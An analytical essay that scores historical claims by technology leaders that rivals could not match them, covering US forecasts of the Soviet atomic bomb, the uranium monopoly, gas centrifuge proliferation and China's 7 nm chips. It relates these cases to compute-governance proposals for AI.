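# How reliable are incumbents' claims that rivals cannot achieve a technical capability

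## What these claims say and how to score them

Firms and governments that lead in a technology often state that a rival cannot match them, or will need a very long time to do so. Some of these statements fail badly. In September 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told the US Secretary of Defense that the Soviet Union would probably test its first atomic bomb by mid-1953, and put the earliest possible date at mid-1950. The Soviet test took place on August 29, 1949, as the historian Michael Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?* Other statements hold. A 1957 National Intelligence Estimate, which gave the joint view of the US intelligence agencies, said that the Soviet Union could not have a defense against ballistic missiles by 1962. Moscow's system began to operate in 1968, according to Abbot Smith, in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, who helped to write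 such papers. (The United States had no such defense in 1957 either, so this was a forecast about a rival rather than a leader's statement about its own lead.)

An incumbent is a firm or state that already has a capability, or an official who speaks for it. A rival is a firm or state that supposedly cannot match the incumbent. An infeasibility claim is a claim that the rival cannot reach the capability, or cannot reach it before a stated or implied date. The question is how often such claims hold, and whether anything visible at the time distinguishes the sound ones from the rest. This matters in practice because several plans for governing artificial intelligence assume that most countries cannot make advanced chips for themselves.

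### What "cannot" may mean

Someone who says a rival cannot do something may mean that the rival will never do it, or only that it will not do it before some date. They may also mean that the rival can make a few specimens but cannot make them in volume. The weakest claim is only that the rival's product will be worse or cost more, though the rival may make it in volume. These claims require different evidence. One specimen is enough to refute "never," but no evidence can confirm it because the rival could still succeed later.

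A claim's milestone is the achievement it is about. Four milestones cover nearly all cases: first demonstration, first working product, volume production, and parity with the incumbent. Speakers often don't say which one they mean, which Gordin calls the problem of specification. Most American forecasters of the late 1940s did not specify whether they meant a working Soviet reactor, a first test, a sizable stockpile, or a means of striking the American heartland. That vagueness let people say "five years" in 1945 and again in 1947 and 1949.

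Whether the claim "China cannot make 7-nanometer chips" is true depends on the milestone. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, by a nominal size, and smaller is newer. In July 2022 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyze them, found 7 nm technology in a Bitcoin-mining chip from SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others). *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* called it the most advanced SMIC product TechInsights had seen, and a possible step toward a "true" 7 nm process. From then on, the claim was false if the milestone was a first demonstration. It became false for mainstream products too in 2023, when Huawei put an SMIC 7 nm processor in a phone.

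Weeks after the phone appeared, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale." The phone did not contradict her, because she was talking about volume. In June 2025 another Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, said Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) also reports his warning against a false sense of security. A year later, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) still named manufacturing capacity as a more immediate obstacle than design skill to replacing Nvidia, the dominant American designer of AI chips.

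So the sentence was still true in mid-2026 if "make" means "make enough to replace Nvidia's AI chips," and also if it means "reach parity." Jason Abt, in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, judged SMIC's first 7 nm work to be below the level of the three biggest foundries. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that a newer phone processor has denser circuits but is still significantly less efficient than its global peers.

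### The score

Scoring a claim takes eight entries. The CIA's 1948 estimate fills them like this:

| Entry | The 1948 claim |
|---|---|
| Speaker and interest | CIA, advising the Secretary of Defense; no obvious stake in a late date |
| Exact words | "probable date by which they will have exploded their first test bomb": mid-1953 |
| Date of claim | September 20, 1948 |
| Milestone | First demonstration |
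| Predicted date | Mid-1953 (earliest: mid-1950) |
| Actual date | August 29, 1949 |
| Outside help to the rival | Agents inside the American project; German specialists |
| Lead-time ratio | 0.2 (0.5 against the earliest date) |

The lead-time ratio is the number of years the rival took divided by the number the incumbent predicted, with both counted from the date of the claim:

lead-time ratio = (actual date − date of claim) ÷ (predicted date − date of claim)

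The ratio is the time the rival took divided by the time the incumbent predicted. If an incumbent says a rival needs 10 years and the rival gets there in 4, the ratio is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. A ratio below 1 means the rival was faster than predicted. The ratio is about 0.9 ÷ 4.8, or 0.19, for the 1948 claim and 11 ÷ 5, or 2.2, for the missile-defense estimate.

Counting from the date of the claim matters because the same forecast can score very differently depending on when it was made. A forecast of "five years" for the Soviet bomb scores almost 0.8 if made in the autumn of 1945, which is decent, but 0.2 if made in September 1948.

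The meaning of a ratio above 1 depends on the claim's wording. If the speaker said "not before 1962" and the rival succeeded in 1968, the claim was correct. If the speaker gave a best guess, a high ratio means the speaker overrated the rival. Smith lists a 1950 forecast that Soviet forces would get jet medium bombers in 1952; they got them in 1954, so the ratio is 2. Where a speaker gives a range, it is only fair to calculate a ratio for each end. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, once gave Congress a range of 5 to 20 years. A claim of "never" has no number to divide by, so it counts as failed on the day the rival succeeds. Because a ratio of 0.5 can mean the rival succeeded one year early or ten, the dates belong beside it.

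Two other entries call for judgment, one of which is the speaker's interest. According to Gordin, the US Air Force, whose job was to deliver atomic bombs, favored short estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to build one, while the Navy, perhaps fearing for its relevance, favored long ones, and both could find supporting data. Raimondo's department administered the controls whose success was in question. That does not make her 2023 statement wrong, but its exact wording shows that she reported only an absence of evidence and made no prediction, so the statement gets no ratio.

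The entry for each case also records whether the rival had outside help. A claim still fails if the rival reaches the milestone with stolen designs or imported machines, but the help affects what we can learn from the case about another rival that may not get any. Outside help is easy to record wrongly. The title of TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* rules out foreign machines, but the text mentions restrictions only on the most advanced ones. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, notes that SMIC reportedly relied on an older type of machine for printing circuits, which only a Dutch and a Japanese company supplied in Lin's data.

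An export control, which is a legal limit on selling specified goods, software or knowledge abroad, counts as a claim to be scored only if an official attaches a prediction to it. A government can impose one while fully expecting the rival to achieve the capability anyway, only later and at greater cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes one example, the American rules of October 2022, which barred sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organizations and restricted the equipment for making them.

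### Claims that are open, and claims that nobody remembers

A claim is open if its date has not arrived and the rival has not reached the milestone. Counting only settled claims makes incumbents look less reliable than they are, because a claim such as "not within ten years" can be proved wrong at any time during the ten years but can be proved right only at the end.

Suppose ten such claims, each covering ten years, were made at the end of 2020. By the end of 2026, three of the rivals have succeeded and seven have not. So 30 percent of the claims have failed so far, and the final figure could be anywhere from 30 to 100 percent. Counting only the settled claims would give three failures out of three. The seven open claims already provide some information, since six of their ten years have passed, so each will end with a ratio of at least 0.6.

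A harder problem is that some cases attract more attention than others. Smith tried to calculate a success rate for the National Intelligence Estimates but gave up. Smith guessed that nearly twenty years of estimates contained at least 25,000 judgments. Most were so easy that a high score would have meant little, and many others could not be checked. Smith also observed that important estimates attract more attention when they prove wrong than when they prove right.

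The distortion can be large. Suppose incumbents made 200 infeasibility claims and 20 of them failed, a rate of 10 percent. If half of the failed claims become well-known stories but only one in twenty of the claims that held does, a historian looking for cases will find ten that failed and nine that held, and might conclude that such claims fail about half the time. Nine chosen cases from nuclear technology, computing, aerospace, semiconductors and AI therefore cannot yield a rate, however carefully anyone scores them. Estimating a rate requires a list of claims compiled without regard to their outcomes. Chosen cases can still show how a claim came to fail or hold.

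Some claims are also never tested. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that Russia, France, China, Argentina, Sweden or Switzerland might build an atomic bomb in five years. Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland have never built one, but that is little evidence against the estimate, which assumed that a country would see the effort through.

### How advanced chips reach an AI developer

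Nvidia designs its processors and pays a foundry, usually Taiwan's TSMC, to manufacture them. By Lin's figures, American companies sold 96 percent of the world's chip-design software around 2021, but Lin doubts that chip design is easy to monopolize. Software and blueprints move between countries more easily than machines, and firms in China, South Korea and Europe already design chips.

Chips are made on a wafer, a thin disk of silicon. Machines deposit a film of material, print a circuit pattern on it, and etch the pattern into the film, then repeat the process for each layer. The printing step, called lithography, largely determines how fine the circuits can be. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). Making the most advanced chips economically requires extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML builds EUV machines. Other steps get less publicity but are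 nearly as concentrated in Lin's data. Two American firms made all the electrochemical coating tools, and two Japanese firms made 96 percent of the tools that spread light-sensitive coating on wafers for DUV and EUV printing.

Node names no longer match the size of features on the chip, as Sastry and colleagues explain, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process. The leading AI chips of 2025 were made on nodes of 3 to 5 nm, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's manufacturing at that level.

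An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as a processor. HBM is stacked memory placed right beside the processor, which would otherwise have to wait for data. The Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron make it. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory and processor.

The scarcest of these inputs changes from year to year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the tightest limit in late 2024 and memory as the tightest in 2025, and forecasts that the memory shortage will last through 2027. In 2025 the four biggest American designers of AI chips took more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced processor output. A claim that a rival cannot produce AI chips in volume may therefore be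 correct because the rival lacks memory, even if its processor factories are doing well.

Chip volume matters so much because training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a large body of data, and more operations generally produce a more capable model. An American executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single chip would need 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,000 years, to reach that threshold. A hundred thousand of them, working together without loss, would need about 12 days. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), put the leading American training runs at about 100,000 chips, with clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 to follow. If Kessler's figure of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025 was right, they would have filled two clusters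 of 100,000, with slower chips and none left over for serving users.

### Compute governance

Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring, limiting or allocating the chips it runs on. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips suit this purpose better than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy: inspectors can find and count chips, owners can withhold them, and very few companies can make them. That last property makes chips a chokepoint, an input with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny it to others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would move every set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. A country that could secretly make its own chips could escape this scheme, so the scheme depends on the judgment that no country can. Koopmanschap and Barten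 make that judgment explicitly in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Based on the positions of TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers, they state that covert factories cannot produce frontier AI chips today, and they expect this to stay true in the coming years. This is an infeasibility claim, and it is still open. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it outdated to see American chips as a permanent chokepoint, partly because of reported smuggling through third countries. But smuggled chips are made by someone else, so smuggling doesn't show whether a rival could make its own.

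## The Soviet atomic bomb and the uranium monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some of its officials expected control of the uranium supply to preserve that monopoly for a long time. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium can be used directly in a bomb. A country must either separate out that fraction, as the Americans did at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, or turn some of the rest into plutonium in a reactor, as they did at Hanford, Washington. Both methods require uranium ore, and General Groves, who had run the American project, controlled nearly all the ore that the world's mines were then producing.

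### The forecasts

Most of the forecasts below come from Gordin, but the CIA's 1946 forecast and the British one come from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), by a member of the CIA's history staff. Each ratio compares a forecast with the date of the first Soviet test, August 29, 1949.

| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Lead-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 28, 1945 | Groves, at the War Department | 3 years for the science and 5 for the industry "by major effort"; 7 to 10 at a peacetime pace | 0.8 (5 years) or 0.5 (8 years) |
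| Oct. 9, 1945 | Groves, to the House | 5 to 20 years, depending on how "all-out" the effort and how lax the security | 0.8 to 0.2 |
| Oct. 18, 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | Perhaps 6 years | 0.6 |
| Nov. 29, 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 years in secrecy, "more likely the latter" | 0.25 to 0.19 |
| Dec. 10, 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | "Perhaps two years" | 1.9 |
| 1946 | Bethe and Seitz, physicists | 5 years | About 0.7 |
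| Oct. 31, 1946 | CIA (then under another name) | "Stage of production" between 1950 and 1953 | 0.9 to 0.4 |
| April 14, 1948 | J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of Los Alamos | Not "for a long time to come" | None (no date) |
| May 1, 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | At least 4 years; 1970 would be no surprise | 0.3 (4 years) |
| July 23, 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | 0.45 |
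| Sept. 20, 1948 | CIA | Earliest mid-1950, probably mid-1953 | 0.5 and 0.2 |

Groves's September figures are hard to check for accuracy because it is unclear whether the five years for industry should be added to the three for science.

Groves heavily hedged his famous November estimate. In his testimony to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), he named no country. He said a nation working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years, while one with a great deal of help from the United States, England and from Switzerland, which made precision machinery, would need five to seven. When the chairman asked whether this was a pure guess, Groves said it was his guess, based on what the work had required of the Americans, and that the true figure might be 40 to 50 years.

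The Soviet Union worked in secret but had help from spies, so it is debatable which range applies. But Groves also told the senators that "in any case" there would be at least five to seven years to settle the world's problems. The Soviet test came three years and nine months later, which is 0.75 of even his lowest figure, five years.

Some people instead underestimated how long a rival would need to build the bomb. Vandenberg's estimate of two years was too short, and within months he had raised it to five. Newspapers reported that the physicist Mark Oliphant had said any nation could have the bomb within six months. Groves correctly told the senators that this was impossible.

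### What the Trust controlled

The United States and Britain formed the Combined Development Trust in 1944 to buy up uranium and thorium ore around the world. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Manhattan Project paid tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account so that Congress would not see the purchases.

Gordin puts the Trust's share at 97 percent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. In a secret letter of December 3, 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves claimed 97 percent only for the output of countries that were already producing. The Trust's share of ore still in the ground was lower. South Africa had 60 percent of the large, lower-grade deposits that miners could soon work, and Sweden, outside the Trust, had 40 percent. Other large deposits were so poor that a country might develop them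 in ten years or more, and only if it ignored the cost. The Trust's countries held 35 percent of these, and Russia and Argentina held the rest.

Groves also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. This number is more useful than the 97 percent for judging the chokepoint, because even a small share of the world's supply would be enough for a rival if it came to 100 tons. The Trust therefore had to keep the Soviet Union away from almost every usable deposit, and Groves conceded in the same letter that complete control was impossible.

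The Combined Policy Committee, the American, British and Canadian body to which the Trust reported, discussed the letter that month. Its members heard that the Soviet and Argentine deposits would require "a revolution in extraction technique." Groves added that there was no evidence of high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. The committee then reaffirmed the policy of seeking exclusive control of all deposits.

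### Where the Soviet ore came from

Before the war, uranium was used mainly to make a yellow pigment, so few people had looked for it and most thought it was rare. Gordin explains that it turned out to be reasonably plentiful once governments began to search. Soviet prospectors searched Central Asia, and a German who had directed the Joachimstal uranium mines in Czechoslovakia looked for ore near Tashkent. According to Steury, by 1946 the Soviets were also mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. Soviet ore was usable even though it was poor, often containing only 1 or 2 percent uranium, while the best ore under American control contained 50 percent or more.

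Most of the ore, however, came from countries the Red Army had occupied. In a note on the joint American intelligence estimate of July 1949, the State Department put Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year. Of that, 470 to 700 tons came from outside the Soviet Union, mainly from Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, and from Czechoslovakia. If these figures were right, annual production was more than five times the minimum stock Groves had assumed. His 1945 letter mentions neither Saxony nor Czechoslovakia.

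American analysts had strong evidence of this supply two years earlier and explained it away. In December 1946, a chemical engineer from a factory at Bitterfeld, near Berlin, reported that it had begun to make very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers showed three rail cars of it going to a uranium plant near Moscow. Steury reports that this much calcium implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

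In their report of June 1, 1947, the analysts calculated that the calcium implied two large plutonium reactors. But they estimated that the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in stock and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve, which they judged too little for such a project. They concluded that the Soviet program was going badly and had at most a very small pilot reactor, not that their ore estimate was too low. That estimate was based on prewar geological surveys, and the analysts trusted it more than a well-placed witness, even though wartime aerial photographs supported the witness's account.

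A year later, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum from the agency's director to President Truman, said that earlier figures for Soviet uranium had been too low. It therefore raised the number of bombs the Soviets might have by 1955. But it kept mid-1953 as the probable date of the first bomb, although the shortage of ore had been a main reason for expecting it so late.

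From April 1946, Western governments restricted sales of any equipment that might help to produce uranium. In March 1948, CIA analysts assumed that the controls were working and that Soviet atomic plants were short of equipment. Steury thinks this assumption probably explains why the agency moved its forecast toward 1953.

Gordin counts the uranium shortage among the things that slowed the Soviet project most but gives no figure in years. The Soviets needed four years from Hiroshima, and the Americans had needed three and a half. Burr (2009), of the National Security Archive, writes that spying saved the Soviets a year or two, so without it they might have taken five or six years, or one and a half to two and a half more than the Americans. Poor ore, ruined industry and the needs of a hungry population all contributed to that delay, so the ore alone probably accounts for less than two years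 of it. This estimate is rough, because the Soviets had begun work on the physics during the war and had other advantages that may hide part of the delay. Even allowing for that, it is hard to reach the 15 years in Groves's Senate testimony.

### Why insiders expected a longer delay

Gordin found that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates, and that the shorter ones proved more accurate. The insiders' own experience with the project partly explains their longer estimates. Groves told the senators that Hanford alone had used more than 10,000 subcontractors, at least half of which needed special know-how, and that some of this know-how had taken American industry over 18 months to acquire. His argument was largely about tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Physicists, by contrast, tended to think that the secret of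 the bomb was its physics. Many had met the leading Soviet physicists before the war and considered them as able as their colleagues at Los Alamos.

Groves had also asked American industrialists what the Soviets could do, and the historian Houghton (2014) describes their answers in *(W)Archives*. An official at the chemical company DuPont, which had built an ammonia plant in Moscow, said Soviet mechanics were so poor that they let machines "pound" themselves to death. At a meeting on June 1, 1945, DuPont's president said the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, assuming they had the basic plans. A Union Carbide executive said they would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant, which separates uranium by forcing it as a gas through millions of fine barriers.

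The Soviets took the plutonium route for their first bomb, so the ten-year estimate for a diffusion plant did not apply. After the test, the CIA inferred in *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) that a Soviet production reactor had been running since about October 1948. That is a little over three years after the meeting, or about 0.7 to 0.8 times the DuPont president's figure. His estimate was much closer than Groves's, perhaps because he was estimating the time for one plant and assumed the Soviets had the plans.

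Groves knew about the secret ore purchases, which gave him another reason to expect a delay. Most outsiders did not know about the monopoly, so they did not lengthen their estimates to account for it.

The insiders had far less information about what was helping the Soviets. Soviet agents in the Manhattan Project had sent home important details of the American work. Gordin notes that Groves, who knew the most about this spying, seems not to have allowed for it. The CIA did not believe the Soviets had gained anything from it, a view it held until at least 1950, according to Steury. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues note in *Book Review Roundtable* that scholars still disagree about how much the spying mattered. The American government also knew a good deal about the German specialists in the Soviet Union. Nikolaus Riehl, whose firm had made uranium metal for the Nazis, was producing it near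 Moscow, and the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz ran a laboratory on the Black Sea. But the analysts judged that the lack of good ore cancelled out whatever the Soviets gained from Germans and spies.

Stalin could divert labor and materials from a population that badly needed them, and strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe. Groves had considered something like this and dismissed it. He told the senators that forced labor was useless for anything beyond plain physical work, and he doubted that countries asking America for loans could afford such a project. In Gordin's account, terror could speed up mining and construction but not physics. The bomb therefore arrived at roughly the time the physicists had expected, even though most of the difficulties were the industrial ones Groves had named.

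Because of secrecy, Groves and his colleagues thus knew the obstacles in detail but not the ways around them. I would not treat this as a general rule about secret information, since it rests on about a dozen people. Several physicists who gave short estimates had also worked on the bomb, and the insiders differed from the outsiders in profession and politics as well as access. Statistical studies of later nuclear intelligence are a better test of whether such errors are typical.

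### Whether Groves misjudged only the effort

One possible defense of Groves is that he identified the right obstacles and misjudged only how hard the Soviets would try. His early statements support this. In September he gave a shorter figure for a "major effort" than for a peacetime program, and in October he said that the difference between 5 and 20 years depended on how hard a country tried and how far it ignored security. Even in his secret letter on uranium, he allowed for Russian ore if the Soviets "completely disregarded" the cost of producing it, which Stalin came close to doing. The low end of the October range implied a Soviet bomb in late 1950, about a year after it arrived.

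The defense works less well for the Senate testimony. The long and short ranges there rested on different assumptions about secrecy and foreign help, and the long one made no allowance for a crash program. In June 1948 Groves went further, writing in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not have built a bomb in less than a decade even if America had sent them complete blueprints in 1945. That claim made no allowance for effort, and the Soviets refuted it 14 months later. He had also misjudged their access to ore because he overlooked the mines in Saxony and Czechoslovakia. So Soviet effort may explain most of the error in his October forecast, but much less of the error in the later ones.

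### A fixed date and a vague milestone

Gordin sees the habit of repeating "five years" even in the CIA's forecast of September 1948, which gave two dates for a Soviet bomb. The first, mid-1950, was about five years after the first American bombs, and the second, mid-1953, was about five years after the forecast.

In October 1946, CIA analysts expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947, they doubted that a bomb was possible before 1953 and were almost certain that it was impossible before 1951. By July 1948, they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest. They repeated this estimate on August 24, 1949, five days before the test, and, as Burr recounts, again on September 20, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it. Steury judges that the forecasts became "more precise but less accurate." The late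 date stayed at 1953 for three years, and the analysts grew more confident in it though they had little new evidence.

The score also depends on what the forecast predicted. In 1946 the analysts spoke of developing a bomb "to the stage of production." The Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951, according to Burr, and began to make them in quantity in 1953. If "production" meant volume production, the 1946 forecast was correct, and the analysts went wrong only when they applied the same dates to a first test. Groves was ambiguous too. He told the senators how long a nation would need to "produce a bomb," and then described this as catching up to where America stood, which is much harder.

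The CIA had given two dates, which helped its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, defend himself in Congress in October 1949. He said the estimate had been off by only "a few months," which is roughly true of the earliest date, mid-1950, but the agency's most probable date was off by nearly four years. One senator called the estimate a "very bad mis-estimate."

In July 1949 the joint committee that prepared the estimate also knew that the Soviets were making heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. It calculated that such reactors could not yield enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. Graphite can also slow neutrons, but the State Department noted that there were not even rumors of suitable Soviet graphite, though it could not rule it out. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the head of the Soviet project, Igor Kurchatov, had told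 Stalin in 1946 that they would use graphite because it was quicker. The committee's calculation may have been sound for heavy-water reactors, but the reactor that made the plutonium for the Soviet bomb used graphite.

### Houghton's organizational explanation

*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) attributes the failure mainly to how the government organized its intelligence, and compares the Soviet case with the wartime effort against Germany. From 1943 Groves controlled all intelligence on the German atomic project, and by late 1944 his people had found strong evidence that Germany would not have a bomb in time. After the war the government dismantled this organization and scattered the work among several agencies. Collection became piecemeal, and analysts often filled the gaps with American and German experience. Houghton rejects the usual excuse that the Soviet Union was too closed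 to see into.

The reviewers in the *Book Review Roundtable* do not accept his explanation. Timothy McDonnell notes that the Americans became sure about Germany only after an invasion gave them access to German scientists and laboratories, which was never possible in the Soviet Union. Joshua Rovner argues that centralization would not have helped, because hardly any officials had the right answer and a stronger chief would only have given more authority to the wrong one. Nancy Gallagher thinks Groves was part of the problem, because he and his allies wanted to keep the monopoly and shut out scientists who favored international control of atomic energy, some of whom had predicted a Soviet bomb by 1949. Groves may well have had that motive, but Gallagher's account fits Oppenheimer poorly. She presents him as one of those who understood how quickly the Soviets could move, yet in 1948 he too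 expected them to need a long time.

The evidence about calcium from Bitterfeld does not fit either side's account well. A source inside the factory supplied good information for months, so the Soviet program was not completely closed. The information was not lost between agencies either, since the analysts used it in their own calculations before rejecting what it implied. Better organization might still have brought in someone to challenge them. Steury also notes that none of the about 80 estimates the CIA's analytical office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb, which suggests that its leaders were not paying much attention to it. Willard Machle, the agency's head of scientific intelligence, gave a narrower explanation a month after the test, complaining to Hillenkoetter that the estimates of Soviet uranium had rested "entirely on geologic reasoning."

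## Gas centrifuges and the limits of supply controls

Groves expected a long American monopoly because ore was scarce and the industrial task was large. The industrial task remained an obstacle for longer. Through the 1950s, a country that wanted to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that works in a bomb, still needed something like the Oak Ridge plant, and few countries could build one. The gas centrifuge made such a plant unnecessary. Governments trying to stop the spread of the bomb then had to rely much more on supply controls, which deny a country the parts, materials and designs it would need.

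### How a centrifuge enriches uranium

Natural uranium contains 0.72 percent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and weapons designers want at least 90 percent. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical but slightly heavier, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by weight. In gaseous diffusion, the lighter molecules pass through fine barriers slightly more easily. A centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins the uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules press harder against the wall, and a slow circulation carries the lighter gas to the top and the heavier gas to the bottom, where scoops draw them off.

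Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and R. Scott Kemp describe the process in Physics Today (2008). They measure each step by its separation factor:

separation factor = [P ÷ (1 − P)] ÷ [W ÷ (1 − W)]

A stage's separation factor is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in its enriched stream divided by the same ratio in its depleted stream. The factor is at most 1.004 for diffusion and usually 1.2 to 1.5 for a centrifuge, and the gains multiply from stage to stage. Enriching uranium from 0.72 to 90 percent uranium-235 multiplies the ratio of the two isotopes by about 1,240. This takes at least 1,800 diffusion stages at a factor of 1.004, or at least 18 centrifuge stages at 1.5. Real plants need more than the minimum because they send depleted gas back to earlier stages. Wood and colleagues put the number at 30 to 40 for a first-generation centrifuge plant.

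| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Separation factor | At most 1.004 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Stages to weapons grade | At least 1,800 | 30 to 40 |
| Power per square meter | 10,000 watts | 160 watts |
| Example | Oak Ridge in wartime | A plant for one bomb a year |
| Size | 44 acres under one roof | A high-school cafeteria |
| Staff | 12,000 at the peak | A handful of engineers, a few dozen technicians |
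| Electricity | Nearly three times Detroit's | One diesel generator |

The two example plants come from Kemp (2014), *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*. Milan (2025) reproduces the passage in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. For the same output, the gap in power use was smaller, at least at first. The German chemist Wilhelm Groth told Time, in *Atoms at Retail*, that centrifuges needed one-tenth as much electricity as diffusion plants. But a small diffusion plant is hard to build, because it needs its whole chain of stages before it yields any weapons-grade uranium.

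According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), about 5,000 simple centrifuges can make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one implosion bomb or half of a cruder gun-type bomb. An assembly line with perhaps 15 to 30 workers, making 20 machines a day, would finish them in 250 working days. The German firm Degussa offered an early model for $235, or about $1,800 in 2012 money, so the machines for a whole plant would cost under $10 million. *Time* gave a price of about $1,000 instead, which would still keep the total for the machines below $40 million in 2012 money. Buildings, piping and control systems would cost extra.

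### How the design spread

The Americans worked on centrifuges during the war but gave up because they could not make bearings that lasted at the speeds required. German and Austrian prisoners in the Soviet Union started from the failed American design and, with Soviet colleagues, had built a very good machine by 1953. One of the prisoners, the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, went home in 1956. Two years later the United States hired him to build the machine again at the University of Virginia.

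The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, treated its own centrifuge research as secret but released Zippe's reports to the public between 1958 and 1960. According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski, it did so partly because classifying a foreigner's work was inconvenient and partly because it doubted the Soviet design's potential. That doubt is the closest this case comes to a failed claim of infeasibility, although it concerned a machine rather than a rival and had no date. Most of the programs that followed, from Israel's to Brazil's, used the reports as their starting point.

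By 1960 the Commission had changed its mind. Its chairman, John McCone, warned that a centrifuge plant "could be simply housed," need little power and be hard to notice from outside, though he saw no immediate prospect of anyone making weapons material this way. Union Carbide, which had given the ten-year estimate for a Soviet diffusion plant, advised the Commission that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes this advice and notes that a country would still have had complex technical problems to solve. American delegations persuaded every Western research program to classify its designs, but nine countries had successful programs within a decade.

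McCone did not know that the Soviet Union had opened a centrifuge plant in 1957. American intelligence routinely judged that the Soviets had no centrifuges, and learned otherwise only after the Soviet Union collapsed, some 34 years after the plant opened. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, an American estimate also stated confidently that China had no centrifuge technology, when Chinese engineers were already working on their second generation of machines. What a rival has already done should be easier to judge than what it will do, but a centrifuge plant gives off so little heat and gas that analysts had almost nothing to observe.

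A chokepoint restricts a particular method, so it does not by itself show that rivals cannot achieve the capability. The claim that a poor country cannot build a gaseous diffusion plant was probably true in 1945 and may still be true, but the claim that a poor country cannot enrich uranium became false because the centrifuge offered another way to do it. The centrifuge method was not secret. Two British scientists had proposed separating isotopes this way in 1919, and the American physicist Jesse Beams had done it with chlorine in 1934. An American who asked in 1945 what else a rival might try would have found the centrifuge among the methods the Manhattan Project had dropped, in this case because of a bearing problem.

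### Kemp's twenty countries

Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who once advised the State Department on nonproliferation, compared centrifuge development in twenty countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, which counts 21 programs, he said his research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He also drew on once-secret American and British government studies, which he says support his view that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials.

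Accounts differ on how many countries developed centrifuges without foreign help. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), says that thirteen of twenty states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives the number as fourteen. Kemp's own chapter in Sokolski also gives fourteen, but defines the group more narrowly as countries that developed simple centrifuges "to a level suitable for making weapons" without foreign assistance. Under that definition, a country with a good enough centrifuge counts even if it has no plant and little or no enriched uranium.

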